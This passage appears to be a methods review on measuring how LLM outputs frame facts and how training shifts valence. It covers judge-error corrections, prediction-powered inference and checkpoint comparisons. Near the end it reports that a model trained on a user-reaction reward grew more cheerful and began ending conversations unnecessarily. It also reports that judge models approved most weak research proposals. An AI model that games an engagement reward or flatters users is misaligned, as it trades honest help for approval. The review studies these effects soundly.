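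| Baseline | What a difference can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The source text | The model changed the frame of the text it was working from | Whether a person would have made the same change |
| A human-written answer | The model frames the facts differently from those writers | Which of the two is closer to neutral |
| The same model under a neutral prompt | The other prompt's goal or wording changed the frame | A preference that the model has under both prompts |
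| An earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in its training) | The model's frames changed during training | Which part of the training changed them |

The source text is the easiest baseline to obtain, but the result depends heavily on the measure. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked language models to improve student essays and short arguments, then compared the sentiment of each text before and after. The English texts became more negative and the German ones much more positive. The models may treat the two languages differently, but the results aren't directly comparable because the English sentiment score was a single number and the German one consisted of three probabilities. Percentage changes were also a problem because one human-written essay had a score very close to zero, which made the change for that set of essays an outlier. Simple differences between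 scores would have avoided this.

Comparison with the neutral prompt gives the best control over content. In *JANUS*, Giannouris and colleagues changed only the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Comparison with an earlier checkpoint gives less control, because a developer may change the training data, the reward and the prompt format between checkpoints. To attribute a shift to one of these changes, researchers need two copies of the model whose training differs only in that respect.

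### FIFO: model-written and human-written news summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (FIFO; Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025, revised 2026) used human writing as the baseline. The study collected 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles. The summaries were generated by 27 older systems, from small models such as BART and T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. The articles come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence human summary.

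Each summary was labeled "framed" if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation, for example by selective emphasis, loaded wording or blame, and "not framed" if it conveyed the core event without one. In one example, the human summary reports a study's finding that some South African burgers and sausages were made from donkey, water buffalo or goat, while a system's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". The label does not record valence, so a summary that flatters a politician and one that attacks the same politician both count as framed.

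A jury of three LLMs (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled every summary by majority vote. An expert in linguistics and framing analysis then labelled a random sample of 320, consulting a second expert about uncertain cases. Agreement between the jury's labels and the expert's had a kappa of 0.616. Pastorino and Moosavi report no kappa between two independent experts, so it is unclear how much more closely a second expert working independently would have matched the first.

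The human summaries were framed least often in health and science (31%) and most often in politics (about 53%). Nearly all of the larger models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many exceeded it in health and science. Smaller models were often below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi suggest that many of these models' summaries were too poor to express a frame clearly. Longer texts were somewhat more likely to be framed (a correlation of 0.19), so part of the difference between systems could come from length.

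#### What the correction does

These rates are corrected for the jury's errors. When the jury labelled a summary "framed", the expert agreed 77.8% of the time. When the jury labelled it "not framed", the expert still called it framed 16.3% of the time. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If J is the share of a system's summaries that the jury calls framed, the corrected rate is

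0.778 × J + 0.163 × (1 − J).

A system with J = 70% gets a corrected rate of 59%, and one with J = 30% gets 35%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 25.

A corrected rate can never fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%, so a system that never framed anything would still appear to frame about one summary in six. The correction also assumes that the jury's labels are equally reliable for all 27 systems, but the 320 expert labels include only about 12 per system, far too few to check this. The expert labeled only model-written summaries, yet the human baselines seem to use the same correction. If the jury makes different errors on journalists' writing, the comparison between models and people could be wrong even if the average corrected rate for models is right.

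### A change in style that looks like a change in frames

The assumption of equal error rates is particularly risky when researchers compare checkpoints, because training often changes a model's style. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the true rate and the rate that a coder reports. The paper's formula, in slightly different notation, is

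reported rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true share of gain-framed answers, s is the share of those that the coder catches, and f is the share of the other answers that it wrongly flags as gain-framed.

Suppose a coder correctly labels 85% of gain-framed answers and wrongly labels 20% of the rest as gain-framed. If 40% of the old checkpoint's answers are truly gain-framed, the coder reports 0.85 × 40% + 0.20 × 60% = 46%. The table compares two possibilities for the new checkpoint.

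| Checkpoint | True rate | False flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| New, with more gain frames | 50% | 20% | 52.5% |
| New, with only a warmer style | 40% | 30% | 52% |

In the second row, a real rise of 10 points appears as 6.5. In the third, the new checkpoint frames facts exactly as the old one did, but its answers contain more encouragement and exclamation marks, and the coder mistakes some of these for gain frames. The reported rate therefore rises by 6 points. A researcher who has only the coder's labels can't tell the two cases apart.

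#### Correcting with the right error rates

Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges:

θ = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Researchers estimate s and f from a sample that people have also coded. If they use the old checkpoint's error rates for both checkpoints, they get the correct result for the real change, (52.5 − 20) / 65 = 50%. But for the change of style they get (52 − 20) / 65 = 49%, which turns a false rise of 6 points into one of 9. Using the new checkpoint's own error rates for the change of style gives the correct result, (52 − 30) / 55 = 40%.

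FIFO's correction would misestimate even the real change. It relies on the share of the coder's labels that are right, which depends on how common gain frames are. At the old checkpoint, 74% of the answers that the coder flags are really gain-framed, as are 11% of those it doesn't flag. Applying these two percentages to the new checkpoint gives a corrected rate of 44% instead of the true 50%, although the coder's behaviour hasn't changed.

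*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar problem in its own method, which also predicts human labels from a judge's output. When the share of positive cases differed between the human-labelled sample and the test data, its estimates were off by as much as 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates were off by less than 0.007 on average. But the Rogan–Gladen correction needed more human labels for the same precision, and it requires s and f to be the same for all the models being compared.

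*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close together, because it divides by their difference. Small samples can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false-flag rate for one set of films was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

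### Why pairing doesn't remove the problem

In a paired design, both checkpoints answer the same questions, so differences in topic can't produce a difference in frames. Any error that affects both answers equally cancels out. Pairing doesn't help with differential error, which occurs at a different rate in each checkpoint's answers.

Let e be the share of all answers that the coder wrongly flags as gain-framed, minus the share that are gain-framed but that it misses. Then

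reported change = true change + (e_new − e_old).

At the old checkpoint, the coder wrongly flags 12% of all answers (20% of the 60% that aren't gain-framed) and misses 6%, so e is 12 − 6 = 6 points. With the warmer style, it wrongly flags 18% and still misses 6%, so e is 12 points. The true change is 0, but the reported change is 0 + (12 − 6) = 6 points, whether or not the questions match. Collecting more pairs would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove this error.

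Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The coder is right about 82% of the old checkpoint's answers and 76% of the new one's. If the new style had instead made the coder miss more gain frames, 12% of all answers rather than 6%, its accuracy would still be 76%, but it would report a fall of 6 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this argument for LLM judges, drawing on older work in epidemiology about diagnostic tests that perform differently in different groups. It recommends checking the judge on the comparison that the study will report.

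Each checkpoint therefore needs its own human-coded sample. It is safer to use separate samples in the estimate from the start than to compare the error rates in two small samples and pool them if they look similar. With 200 human-coded answers per checkpoint, about 120 of which aren't gain-framed, the 95% interval for the difference between false-flag rates of 20% and 30% is about ±11 points, so this comparison would often miss the difference that caused the false result.

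The people who code these samples shouldn't see the LLM's labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this could have biased the human labels towards that verdict.

### Combining human and LLM labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels without assuming anything about the machine's errors. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), also adjusts how much the machine labels count. To estimate how often one checkpoint uses gain frames, researchers would:

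1. Have the LLM code all the checkpoint's answers.
2. Draw a random sample of those answers and have trained people code it.
3. Calculate the share of gain frames according to the people in the sample, according to the LLM in the same sample, and according to the LLM in the full set.
4. Start with the people's share and add λ × (LLM's share in the full set − LLM's share in the sample).

The weight λ is usually between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is higher when the LLM's labels match the human labels more closely.

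The last step works because the LLM's bias is in both of its shares, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining difference reflects how the sample differs from the full set. If the LLM finds a larger share of gain frames in the sample than in the full set, the sample probably contains unusually many, and the share based on people's labels should be lowered a little.

The table continues the example in which only the style changed. Each checkpoint produced 5,000 answers, people coded 200 of them, and λ is 0.5.

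| Share of gain frames | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People, 200 answers | 39% | 42% |
| LLM, the same 200 answers | 45% | 55% |
| LLM, all 5,000 answers | 46% | 52% |
| Combined estimate | 39.5% | 40.5% |

The LLM labels alone give a rise of 6 points, while the combined estimates differ by 1 point. With the error rates in this example, the 95% interval for the change is about ±8 points. Human labels alone would give about ±10, so the 10,000 LLM labels improve precision only modestly. With λ fixed at 1, as in the original method, the interval would be about ±9. *PPI++* notes that the original method can do worse than human labels alone if the machine labels are poor.

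Researchers should work out in advance how many human labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that people who treat machine labels as human labels will plan samples that are too small. In this example, detecting a true change of 5 points with the usual 80% probability would take more than 1,000 human-coded answers per checkpoint. That number could be lower if people code both checkpoints' answers to the same questions.

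#### When the claim is a regression

Researchers may want to know whether a checkpoint's gain frames depend on topic, the severity of a disease or the length of the answer. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for such questions. It first trains a simple statistical model on the human-coded answers to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information. It then replaces each answer's label with

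prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction),

where R is 1 if a person coded the answer and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the researchers selected it for human coding. To keep the predictions honest, the method divides the answers into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. The researchers then run their regression on the new values.

If people code 200 of 5,000 answers chosen at random, each answer's chance of selection, π, is 0.04. Suppose the prediction for one answer is 0.7 and a person codes it as not gain-framed, or 0. Its new value is 0.7 + 25 × (0 − 0.7) = −16.8. That value is meaningless as a label for one answer, but the answer also represents 24 others that nobody checked, and the values are right on average. The method stays valid under differential error as long as the researchers know π and every answer had some chance of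 selection.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one about misinformation, 77.6% of the LLM's labels were correct, but the rate estimated directly from them was off by 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true rate in only 0.6% of repeated samples. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels raised that to 96.2%. The typical error of the corrected estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

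The researchers need the whole set of answers when they draw the sample. If a developer later releases another checkpoint, the researchers can't use the old human labels to correct the LLM's errors on the new checkpoint's answers.

#### Are the human labels right?

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, objects that human coders are inconsistent too, and proposes a check that doesn't need them. An LLM labels a text and then writes new texts from that label. If the new texts are close enough in meaning to the original, the label passes. Before this check can be used, the LLM must recover the right label from a text it wrote itself, and texts written from different labels must clearly differ in meaning.

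Valence codes would probably fail the second condition. "Only 20 in 100 patients have nausea" and "As many as 20 in 100 patients have nausea" state the same fact, so a measure of similarity in meaning may barely distinguish them. Hansen also acknowledges that the check can miss errors that cancel out, where the LLM misreads each label and then exactly reverses the mistake when writing from it. For frames, a well-trained human team still seems to be the better benchmark.

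### Can the choice of LLM coder change the conclusion?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They used 37 labelling tasks from published social science and 18 LLMs, with five to seven prompts per task. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they tested whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, such as Conservative versus Labour manifestos. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each LLM's labels.

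A conclusion counted as wrong if the LLM's labels produced a significant difference where the human labels didn't, produced none where the human labels did, or reversed the direction of the difference. Baumann and colleagues averaged the error rate for hypotheses with no significant difference and the rate for those with one. This average was 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, barely better than the 53% from assigning labels at random. The rate also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on a few tasks, including classifying frames in tweets.

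The choice of coder can even reverse a finding. Where the human labels showed a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in the opposite direction 68.3% of the time. Where they showed none, at least one combination produced a significant difference 94.4% of the time. A researcher who tried several coders and reported only the most interesting result could therefore often claim a difference that the human labels don't support.

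Newer models would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, the best LLM in the study. Some of the "wrong" conclusions may also reflect tiny changes, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a missed effect. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they remained frequent far from it. However, the tasks were easier than real coding in one respect, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed.

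Accurate coding only partly protected against wrong conclusions. In one task, some LLM coders with an accuracy score (F1) of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. One possible reason is that errors were concentrated in one group (differential error), since even a few such errors can create or hide a difference between groups.

Human labels gave the best protection against false discoveries. With only 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers added LLM labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the results from Egami and colleagues, because a valid confidence interval is often too wide to establish a small difference.

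A study of two checkpoints should therefore fix its coder and prompt before anyone sees the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices publicly and reporting the results for every combination tried. If a shift towards gain frames appears with one coder and not with another, researchers have to use the human-coded samples to decide which is right.

### What is known about training and valence?

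Four studies compare models that differ in some part of their training. FIFO measured frames but not their valence, and the other three measured forecasts, judgments and sentiment.

In FIFO, Pastorino and Moosavi compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on the BBC summaries. The fine-tuned versions framed less often, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points. Journalists wrote these one-sentence summaries, so the models may have been imitating a plain house style. The jury may also wrongly flag text in that style less often, which could explain part of the drop.

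#### OptimismBench: forecasts

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models to estimate the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately the probability of not getting it. They used 60 scenarios with no stated probabilities. Their score is

P(good) − (100 − P(bad)),

with both probabilities in percent. They interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

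They compared 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions that developers made from them by further training.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
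| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The score rose in all four Llama pairs and fell in all five Qwen pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that training after the base stage sets the direction of a model's bias, and that this direction differs between model families.

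The direction is questionable, however, because the formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which treats good and bad outcomes alike. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, so it scores −15, which counts as pessimistic. It would get the same score if the two probabilities were swapped. A positive score means only that the probabilities add up to more than 100%, as they would if a model overestimated whatever outcome the question named.

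The table therefore shows that further training changed how consistent the models' probabilities were, but not whether it made the models more hopeful. Because each pair answered the same scenarios, the change in (P(good) − P(bad)) / 2 would be a better measure of hopefulness. If P(good) rose from 50% to 60% and P(bad) fell from 50% to 40%, this measure would rise by 10 points, but the published score would stay at zero.

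Early checkpoints can also fail to give usable answers to many questions. The two larger Llama base models gave a usable answer only 58 to 63% of the time, and the Mistral base model about 11% of the time. A comparison with the chat version then covers only the questions for which the base model gave a usable answer.

Even a sound measure of forecasts might not predict how a model words facts. In a small test with seven models and ten scenarios, every model's score was positive when rating the significance of opportunities and risks, but six of the seven had negative scores when rating how strongly they recommended acting or not acting.

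#### SoundnessBench: judgments

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) had models judge whether machine learning research proposals were methodologically sound. The 12 main models approved an average of 74% of the proposals that expert reviewers had rated as weak. To test whether instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) caused this leniency, the paper compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B.

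| Prompt and version | Weak proposals rejected | Strong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, base | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Standard, tuned | 19.2% | 92.8% |
| Strict, base | 98.7% | 3.4% |
| Strict, tuned | 89.3% | 17.2% |

Under the standard prompt, the base and instruction-tuned versions gave nearly identical results, so instruction tuning probably didn't make this model lenient. But under the strict prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the base version rejected more proposals of both kinds. A comparison of checkpoints can depend on the prompt, so researchers who study frames should use several prompts. This comparison also covers only one pair of models, and approving a proposal is different from describing it favourably.

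#### "Love" reactions: sentiment

The most controlled of these comparisons comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's response with a heart emoji, called a "love" reaction. They then used that prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a Llama 70B model. The versions differed only in the weight of the "love" reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

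Han and colleagues tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one, from a baseline of about one in every 1,000 responses. Responses scored as more positive on a sentiment classifier after this training, and the researchers noticed more cheerful language and exclamation marks when they read them. Response length hardly changed, so it can't explain the result. The high-weight version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

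Because the rest of the training was the same, the added reward almost certainly caused the change in tone. But Han and colleagues' examples are mostly greetings, sympathy and farewells. "May you have a blessed day" is positive but doesn't frame any fact, and a model could write it after a plain list of side effects. The largest increases in love reactions were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users ask for few facts.

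The three versions would be well suited to a study of frames. Researchers could give each one the same medical facts, stating both sides of every statistic, and code its answers for which side they give and how they word the risks. The warmer tone could lead an LLM coder to raise more false flags, so people would have to code a sample from every version.
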